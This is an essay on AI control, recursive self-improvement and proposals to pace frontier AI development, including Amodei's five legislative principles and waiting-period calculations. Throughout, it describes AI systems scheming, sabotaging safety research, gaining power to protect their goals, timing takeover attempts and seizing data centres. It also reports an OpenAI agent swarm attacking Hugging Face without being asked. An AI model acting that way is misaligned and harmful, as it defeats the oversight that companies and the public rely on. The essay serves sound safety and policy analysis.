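Contamination can happen without a single dramatic failure. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that tells an AI system to improve its AI research. At first the system does very well, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more resources and less supervision. Then it runs into obstacles, such as lengthy reviews, legal restrictions and people who want to change its goal. Whenever it makes progress by getting around one of them, training reinforces that behavior. Eventually it may care more about gaining power and protecting its goal than about the research.

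Stix and colleagues base this on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Almost any long project goes better with more resources and without interruption. A scheming system in this position could also sabotage safety research that might expose it. By the time anyone found out, millions of copies might be at work across the company and its partners. The scenario is hypothetical. When Stix and colleagues wrote it in April 2025, researchers had seen only some clumsy scheming in controlled settings.

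If something like this happened, a company could repair its controls promptly after every known incident and still see them fall behind the capabilities of its AI systems. The systems it was trying to control would do some of the research behind each repair.

Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) describes a form of contamination that involves no scheming. A company asks an early, roughly human-level AI system how to align superintelligence, and it produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The staff can't safely test the answer on a real superintelligence, so they accept it and go ahead. If several generations of AI come in between, each must get the next to do sound alignment work as well as behave, and an error can pass down the whole chain. Wentworth thinks this is more likely to lead to disaster than sabotage is, and that control research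 therefore addresses only a small part of the risk.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control, replied that control was never a complete plan. He thinks that stopping early systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research would clearly reduce the danger, and that this justifies a substantial share of safety work, say 20%. He also counts getting useful research out of scheming systems as part of the job. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found where they disagreed, which was on how much of the danger comes from scheming by early systems, but had not really debated it.

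Both versions of the contamination argument depend on how well people can check research. If an AI system claims to have made training cheaper, staff can run the training and look at the bill. They have no equally simple way to check a claim that a future system will be safe. Errors and sabotage would be easier to miss in safety research than in capability research, so automation could widen the gap between the two fields even if AI were equally good at both.

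### More power from the same chips

Control teams try to prevent AI systems from gaining computing power without permission, because a system needs chips to run more copies of itself or train a stronger successor. A company can track its chips and notice unusual use. But in a software explosion, algorithms could improve fast enough for a system to become much more capable on the computing power it already has. Safeguards that look for extra computing power would still catch theft, but they would miss this growth in capability.

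Hastings-Woodhouse cites R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a modest example of what better algorithms can do. It competed with OpenAI's leading reasoning models, although its training allegedly cost less than $6 million. People found those savings, and she expects a self-improving AI to find similar ones much faster.

Stix and colleagues add that such growth might give people outside the company no warning. They also worry that a few executives and trusted researchers with exclusive access to the new systems could use them to gain power over rivals or even an elected government. Controls that keep AI obedient to its company wouldn't prevent that.

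Defenders of control reply that a company in the lead can choose what its AI researchers work on. It could move computing time from capability research to safety research, and better algorithms would let it do more research with that time. It would have plenty to move if Anthropic's figure of about 6% for safety in July is typical. A critic can accept this and still worry, because extra safety research does not by itself restore the value of safeguards that detect extra chips. The company would have to use the research to find other safeguards in time.

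A more basic reply is that a better training algorithm makes no system more capable until someone trains a model with it. As long as controls leave that decision to humans, the company can stop the loop by declining to train the next system. No one should expect controls to contain a system that its owner has told to improve itself as fast as possible. This reply is convincing for large training runs, which take months and are easy to see. It is less convincing for the quicker refinements made after training, and it assumes that a company with close rivals would be willing to stop.

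### Fast but continuous progress

Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether AI will suddenly go from harmless to dangerous. Barak expects a long series of models from several companies, each only somewhat better than the last. He doesn't believe that an alignment method will work one day and fail completely after one more training run of a few hours, which is how he reads the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But he agrees that it would be risky for one company to be far ahead and use its systems only internally. A software intelligence explosion could create both conditions.

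Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he also expects fairly continuous but fast progress. If several AI systems seized a data centre, for example, and were caught before one succeeded for good, he would expect people to learn from those incidents. But he doesn't expect any such incident before a system succeeds.

An example from the same discussion illustrates how steady progress could still lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a system's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act only when it believes the chance has reached 23%. Nothing happens for 22 days, then on the 23rd it makes a serious attempt. A careful company might mislead the system into overestimating its chances by five points. The system would then act on day 18, when its real chance was 18%, and the company would probably stop it and learn from the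 attempt. No one would know the real numbers, and a system might not decide this way.

Continuity doesn't weaken the time argument, because smooth progress can still be too fast. It weakens the silence argument somewhat, since some systems will probably try to hide before they can do it well, but fast progress may leave little time to study them. It weakens the irreversibility argument more. If the last safe system closely resembles the first dangerous one, lessons from it are more likely to carry over, unless the dangerous system behaves differently because it knows it could now succeed. Continuity could either reduce or increase the risk of contamination. Smaller steps would let a company use a well-understood model to check its slightly stronger successor, but there would be more steps at which a flaw could pass unnoticed.

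A slower rise would help against all four. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks runaway self-improvement is possible but a gradual increase is more likely, which could give people time to intervene.

### From these arguments to end-state design

Supporters of end-state design conclude that companies should build protections before they need them. They argue that a system will eventually be able to defeat the controls in force. In an intelligence explosion, that could happen before the company finished its next repair, and the company might get no usable warning. It must therefore already have protections against that system, designed without seeing it fail. Because some protections take years to build, work on them would have to start well before the danger was certain.

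The reasoning is sound if an explosion would outpace repairs, but the company still has to guess what to build. Yudkowsky's third example shows how such a guess can fail. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, an expensive chain of forts designed around the lessons of the First World War. The French command left a gap at the Ardennes forest because it calculated that a German army would need at least three days to get through, and more likely a week, by which time French troops would be in place. The Germans came through faster than that, and France fell. Yudkowsky tells the story to show that a country may get only one chance, but it also shows that protections built years ahead can be designed for the wrong attack.

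Building too much too early also has drawbacks. Strict containment for systems that don't exist yet would slow today's research, including safety research that depends on AI, and might let a less careful company take the lead. It would also divert a company's limited money and staff from weaknesses that its present systems have already exposed.

Finally, if a system were too capable for any control to contain, end-state design would fail too. Wentworth observes that control researchers mostly don't expect their methods to work on superintelligence, although Shlegeris thinks they would probably reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" systems. End-state design is therefore useful only for systems that could defeat today's controls but not the best ones a company could build.

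Within that range, the most promising protections don't depend on guessing the exact threat. The Viking 1 engineers did not need to predict a battery problem to know they should protect the lander's ability to receive updates. Likewise, an AI company can be fairly sure that, whatever goes wrong, it will need a reliable way to stop its systems, records it can trust and a safe earlier version to return to. Supporters of incremental tightening could accept this much, because a company can't repair its controls without these things.

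According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate, verifiable worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, backed by treaties and monitoring of computing hardware, and regard other policies as more or less irrelevant. They do not recommend end-state design. Yudkowsky thinks good engineers succeed at dangerous projects partly by refusing those they don't understand well enough, and that superintelligence is one of them. In its review of their book, Lawfare objects that the argument depends on three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

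## The case for slowing the feedback loop so that controls can keep up

Some people accept both that companies learn mainly from real systems and that a software intelligence explosion could outpace that learning. They would therefore limit the pace of progress so that companies can still fix their controls in time.

A repair arrives in time only if the acceleration factor a, multiplied by the response lag L, is less than the safety margin M, measured in months of progress at the earlier pace. Suppose a company has a three-month lag and a nine-month margin. Its repairs arrive in time only while progress is less than three times as fast as before. At six times the earlier pace, eighteen months' worth of progress would occur during one repair, and the company would need to cut its lag to less than six weeks. Incremental tightening is meant to shorten L, end-state design to widen M, and pacing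 to limit a. The figures in this example are invented, and nobody knows M for a real system.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that safe development needs progress in safety, a way of evaluating risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold progress back. Boaz Barak, who expects visible failures before any catastrophe, also thinks step-by-step control depends on such restraint. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak hopes AI monitoring can keep people in charge but expects them to lose control on the present path. He thinks success would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he knows of no good way to set one.

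*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause. Under pacing, people choose the speed, going faster when comfortable with security and slower when they aren't. Leicht complains that nobody has worked out what this would mean in practice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since offered a fairly detailed answer.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. The damage was minimal, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve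 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one person's estimate, and it depends on capabilities continuing to rise quickly.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. His case for pacing is close to the case for incremental tightening because both assume that people learn from the systems they have, and pacing gives them more time to do so.

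Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei links his phrase "pacing the frontier" to a July 2026 open letter of the same name. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, cites the same letter in noting that many people in the AI industry want to pace progress.

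Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Outside evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping to a speed limit, but no such limit existed in September.

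### Five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out in some detail:

- A company would assess the risks from alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. It would also report serious incidents.
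- Government agencies, or outside bodies with a licence, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors work inside banks.
- A waiting period would keep a much more capable new model out of research on its successors.
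- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no values.

The law would cover only frontier companies. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Amodei wants binding rules because a single company that ignored voluntary ones could endanger the public.

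The power to block models alarms people who distrust regulators. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) raises the same concern about newcomers. It also notes that OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 over fears that look overblown today.

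As a safeguard, Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather give the power to the government than let companies weigh the risks of their own work. The exemption for smaller companies would protect a start-up until it reached the frontier, but nobody seems to have answered the part of Le Pogam's objection about what would happen to it then.

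Other critics doubt that Anthropic will fight for such a law. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who calls the essay very good but points to the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Amodei now says that advocating his five principles will be one of his top priorities.

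Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill and that their party takes over both houses of Congress in January. But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Punto Informatico (2026) notes that he could veto a bill.

### How the waiting period would work

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from routine tasks that AI companies have given their models for years, such as writing code to filter data, to full automation. He thinks AI may soon be capable of full automation and that any company would be foolish to allow it. Dean Ball would also forbid full automation but would leave everything short of it alone. Amodei would restrict some partial automation too, because a waiting period applies even to a model that only assists human researchers.

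Under the rule, a company that trains a model significantly more capable than earlier ones may study it and use it for safety work, but may not use it to make future frontier models more capable until a fixed time has passed. Amodei suggests that the law start with a period of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it, and that Amodei thinks even a short delay will stop a new model from starting on the next generation immediately.

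The wait limits how many times a year the feedback loop can go round. If companies could build each new model instantly, a 14-day wait would allow at most 365 ÷ 14, or about 26, generations a year. Sixty days would allow about 6, and 90 days about 4. Real models take time to build, which lowers the maximum further:

| Waiting period | Generations a year if building takes no time | If building takes a week | If building takes 90 days |
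|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 52 | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 26 | 17 | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

If training takes about three months, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, Anthropic's rule removes only about half a generation a year, while the longest period proposed for law would halve the number of generations. The rule matters more for quick refinements after the main training run, which could otherwise come every few days. Whether it would cover them depends on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities", since small refinements can add up to a large one.

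A waiting period also doesn't limit the size of each step. If each generation doubles some measure of capability, six generations in a year multiply it by 2⁶ = 64. Four generations that each triple it multiply it by 3⁴ = 81, so a company with a longer wait could still end the year further ahead. Amodei's fifth principle, on capability thresholds, might apply to a very large step, but regulators would need a common measure of capability to apply it to every company. Diario TI reports that Amodei sees OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as progress towards one.

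Nor does the rule stop research with older models. While a new model waits, its predecessor carries on with the work, and the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given. That probably explains why the delays in Lifland's modelling are fairly small. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated how far different measures would postpone two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

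| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait assume the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Lifland thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days would help but would prefer a longer one.

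For control, guaranteed time to examine a new model may matter more than the delay itself. Staff who need three months to repair a safeguard could almost finish during a 90-day wait, before the new model had influenced any successor. With a 14-day wait, they might find the problem but would need an extension to fix it.

The safety exemption answers much of Ball's warning that limits on AI research by AI would also hold back safety work. For two weeks, Anthropic's safety researchers can use the newest model while its capability researchers can't, which ought to help safety catch up. But the same finding can serve both safety and capability research, so someone has to decide which work counts as safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic makes this decision itself. Outsiders have some chance to check it, since six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's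 since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. Yet Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that AI companies have not fully kept their promise of such access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

The exemption would also let a scheming model start immediately on safety research, where sabotage is harder to detect, while staff were still learning what it was like.

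### The postponed training run

Anthropic has also postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he also says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision, and that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

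Diario TI describes how Anthropic has used the time. Dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including leaders of capability research, are to follow. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though the total doesn't show how many were serious. It also created tightly restricted computing clusters to make its models' weights harder to steal. Separately, it delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

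Tech Trenches, a personal blog, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can confirm the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October 26 prospectus. Since a false statement there would carry legal risk, the blog's author believes Anthropic did postpone something. But Anthropic alone decides when the delay has served its purpose.

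In Lifland's model, postponing pretraining for six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues. Lifland suspects this is a slight underestimate. The postponement therefore does very little to slow the feedback loop, but it is considerably more useful as time for repairs, since moving staff to security can shorten the response lag even if capabilities keep rising at nearly the same pace.

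### Competitors at home and abroad

Six weeks may still hurt a company with close rivals. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, although Diario TI took him to be admitting it was small. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

Competitive pressure affects even companies that want to slow down. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that each week a company holds back, rivals can use a better model to win its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI has since paused some training after incidents of its own, so competition doesn't rule out every delay. But a company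 can more easily justify a few weeks of repairs than a lasting limit on its speed.

Anthropic itself made this objection in June. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that one which merely let the least careful developers catch up could make everyone less safe (passage reproduced in Russian in The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*, 2026). According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026), the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus dismissed Anthropic's call for a slowdown as "cost-free" rhetoric, arguing that the company was discussing an option it didn't plan to take. The 14-day wait and the postponed training run partly rebut this criticism, since Anthropic has adopted both without waiting for its rivals.

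Amodei proposes to address the problem of American rivals with a law that binds all of them. OpenAI prefers standards that companies agree on among themselves, and its proposal, published within hours of Amodei's essay, gives the government no specific role. Such standards would avoid a powerful regulator but leave each company free to withdraw.

American law can't bind Chinese companies, and the American lead over them is rarely more than six to twelve months. If a 60-to-90-day wait delayed American companies by two to five months, as Lifland's model suggests, even a six-month lead would probably survive. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for would use up the lead. He would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and China's remote access to data centres, while seeking cooperation on safety. These two aims conflict to some extent, because China already suspects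 that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026).

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. Mowshowitz is less worried about competition because he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. Carlsmith thinks the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries.

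### Calls for a ban

Some lawmakers think slowing down is much too weak a response. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in force. Sanders says someone racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, considers Amodei's waiting periods "too fast" and thinks nothing in the proposal would prevent a dramatic acceleration from today's pace.

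Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that a pause would deprive people of great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed the last point. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how he would find out that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined, since the argument about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

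Supporters of a pause disagree about who should go first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China it is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations fail. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt and then restart from a worse position. The writer Scott Alexander favours a global pause but opposes asking careful companies to stop alone, because that could leave humanity worse off if others kept racing. Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. Grace (2026) adds in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that society would be unlikely to forget how to restart a useful technology.

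Limiting computing power for research is a middle option between a short wait and a ban. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of its usual research computing power would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The estimate assumes equal cuts to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. A cap on research computing power would slow research with older models and probably make each step smaller, addressing both gaps left by a waiting period. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap, a progressive tax on research computing below that cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs.

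Amodei prefers his capability thresholds to such caps. Westover objects that thresholds could lead companies to slow down too late, and that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Under commercial pressure, regulators might accept weak safety arguments and approve dangerous work. A cap on computing power would depend less on such judgements. Frontier AI needs large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, and Carlsmith considers this dependence a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain it.

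## How much AI research by AI speeds progress, and whether the speed-up would feed itself

How much anyone would need to slow AI research done by AI depends on how fast it would go if left alone. AI could raise the pace of research once, as better tools have done in many industries, and the pace might then settle at a new level. Or each improvement could help produce the next, so that the pace kept rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham published by METR, distinguishes these two possibilities. It considers both how AI may accelerate research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

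### When the loop speeds up

The simplest model starts from the returns to software research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency means how much a company can get from a given amount of computing power. Suppose AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and they do twice as much research in a month.

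The research also gets harder. r is defined so that efficiency doubles when cumulative effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But twice as many researchers are now doing the work, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the last, so a workforce twice the size finishes it in 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much effort, so even the doubled workforce needs 1.19 times as long. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a month.

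| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 months | 25 months |

At r = 1 the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, and efficiency keeps doubling at a steady rate. Above 1 the researchers multiply faster than the problems get harder, so progress accelerates. Below 1 progress slows but doesn't stop. With r at 0.8, the company still completes ten doublings in about two years, making its software about a thousand times as efficient.

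When r is above 1, the formula gives the absurd result that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With r at 2, they would fit into three and a half months. There must be some limit to how efficiently software can use a chip, so Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, lower r a little after every doubling until it reaches zero at that limit.

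If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1, the dividing line, after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the limit. Davidson and Houlden guess that the limit lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the first system able to automate AI research fully. Progress would then accelerate for about the first 1 to 2.7 orders of magnitude, an improvement of between 10 and 500 times. After that it would slow down, though it might still be very fast by present standards. Davidson and Houlden warn that their way of lowering r could be too aggressive or too conservative.

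### Estimating the returns

In the Forethought paper that warned about guardrails becoming insufficient, Eth and Davidson tried to estimate whether r is above or below 1. They compared how fast software efficiency and cumulative research effort grow. If efficiency doubles every six months and effort doubles every twelve, r is 2. If effort instead doubles every five months, r is 5/6, or about 0.83.

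To measure efficiency, they looked at how much less computing power AI systems came to need for the same level of performance:

| Kind of AI | What became more efficient | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2017 | Running the system | 15 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Training | 16 months |
| Language translation (two analyses) | Training | 4 and 6 months |
| Go | Training | 4 months |
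| Dota, a video game | Training | 25 days |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | Training | 8 months (5 to 14) |
| Language models since November 2021 | Cost of running | 3.6 months |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models. They consider eight months too slow, because it leaves out refinements made after the main training run, and 3.6 months too fast, because it includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settle on about six months. They measure research effort by the number of human researchers in the field, and find that software has probably been improving faster than that number has grown, which would put r above 1.

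Neither growth rate is very reliable. The rate for software covers only efficiency, the part of progress that people can measure, and misses improvements such as the one that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT. Eth and Davidson think these new capabilities may have mattered more than efficiency, in which case they have underestimated r. An error in the other direction comes from counting researchers but not the chips they used. AI companies had far more computing power every year, and some of the progress must have come from the additional experiments this made possible. A software loop would not have that growth in computing power.

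Davidson and Houlden adjust the estimate downwards because the supply of chips is fixed, and upwards because AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they put the chance that progress would accelerate at first at about 60%. That figure follows from the range, because they spread the probability evenly between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, and 58% of that scale lies above 1. The same method would give 43% for a range of 0.3 to 2.5. The historical data are therefore much stronger evidence that r is near 1 than that it is above or below 1.

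### How fast and how far

AI could also speed up research a great deal as soon as it took over the work from humans, which makes it less important whether progress then accelerates. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They estimate that software would then improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

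Davidson and Houlden base this number on several kinds of evidence, all rather weak. Five AI researchers estimated that overall progress would speed up by 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5, which corresponds to about 10 times for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs or better use of small experiments, their answers implied 28 times. Work behind the scenario *AI 2027* suggests 21 times by one method, and by another, 5 times for a superhuman programmer and 417 times for a superhuman researcher. The superhuman researcher would be considerably more capable than the systems Davidson and Houlden have in mind.

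The resulting forecast is about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. These are years of total progress at recent rates, from better software and more chips together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to each, so three years of total progress would require six years' worth of software progress. Fitting three years of total progress into one would be like going from GPT-2 to the model behind the original ChatGPT, or from that model to o3, within a year.

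One of the two figures of about 60% is the chance that the loop speeds up after AI takes over, and the other is the chance that a great deal of progress happens within a year. That much progress could happen without any further acceleration. If software improved eight times as fast and the number of chips stayed the same, overall progress would be four times as fast, so four years of progress would take one year even if r were exactly 1.

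The speed-up also compounds more slowly in their model than in the table at the start. The table assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much in a month. In practice they get in each other's way and compete for chips, so Davidson and Houlden multiply the time for each successive doubling by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is below 1 when extra labour brings diminishing gains. If 900 times the labour makes research only eight times as fast, p is about 0.3, because 900^0.3 is close to 8. With r at 1.2, each doubling then takes 0.97 of the time of the last, instead of 0.89. After ten doublings the pace has risen by 40%, whereas under the table's assumption it would have more than tripled. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but it speeds up or slows down more gradually. Starting from the same eightfold speed-up, an r of 0.8 would still bring about 2.4 years of progress in the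 first year, if we ignore the ultimate limits.

For control, then, the first jump may matter more than whether the pace keeps rising afterwards.

Other forecasts differ widely. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, while in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a transition of days or weeks was plausible. The median scenario behind *AI 2027* is faster than about 80% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations. They call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They hold the number of chips constant, although companies would presumably keep buying more, which would speed up progress. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand a new system, make it safe or take legal advice, all of which would slow progress down.

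### Computing power for experiments

The objection with the most evidence is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company that automates its research gets far more labour but no more computing power for experiments. How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another.

Suppose again that AI multiplies research labour by 900, and that labour and computing power were equally important to begin with. If the two were perfect substitutes, total research input would rise about 450-fold. With an elasticity of 1, it would rise 30-fold (the square root of 900). With an elasticity of 0.5, it would less than double however many AI researchers the company added, because they would be waiting for experiments to finish. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1 and call this assumption important.

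Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in 2025, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models and got opposite answers. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were substitutes, so AI systems doing research could compensate for a shortage of chips. Their other model accounted for the size of the leading AI systems, since the most important experiments may have to be nearly as large as those systems. In that model, the two inputs were complements, so a shortage of chips could stop an explosion. With data from only four companies, it is hard to say which model is closer to the truth.

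Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. A company whose training methods become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips, and can likewise shorten its training runs. This argument holds if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but not if each new generation of AI requires larger ones, because the company would then use the gains to run larger experiments rather than more of them. Whitfill and Wu's two models are, in effect, about this question.

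Researchers' impressions don't settle the question either. Those interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. The earlier estimate, that a company would progress about six times more slowly with a tenth of its research computing power, is for a company whose researchers are AI systems. The slowdown is greater there because the company would lose most of its workforce along with its experiments, since both run on the same chips.

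### The work that stays with people

Another limit comes from the tasks that AI can't do. If AI made 80% of research a hundred times faster and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would take 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of the original time, so it would go about 4.8 times as fast. At 95%, it would go about 17 times as fast. A company in this position would have almost free labour for most of its work but would still have to wait for a few people to make decisions.

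Efficiency data are little help in predicting when AI will be able to do those last tasks. If researchers halve the computing power a system needs and change nothing else, the company can run twice as many copies. But if one copy can't choose a good research direction, a second copy probably can't either. The feedback in the simple model would then speed up only the work that AI already does. Eth and Davidson point out that a company can usually convert efficiency into capability by using the computing power it has saved to train a larger system, but they still treat efficiency and capability as distinct. Nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency it would take to produce a system that can set a research agenda.

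This objection is a strong reason to doubt that an explosion will come soon but a weak reason to doubt that one will ever come, because the same arithmetic implies that the last few tasks bring the largest gains. When AI takes over the final 5% in the example, the speed-up jumps from about 17 times to 100. A company could see moderate acceleration for years and wrongly conclude that the feedback was weak, when progress was limited because people were still doing the slowest part. AI did none of the work that Anthropic measured in September entirely on its own, so any speed-up there comes from partial automation.

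### METR's study of Anthropic

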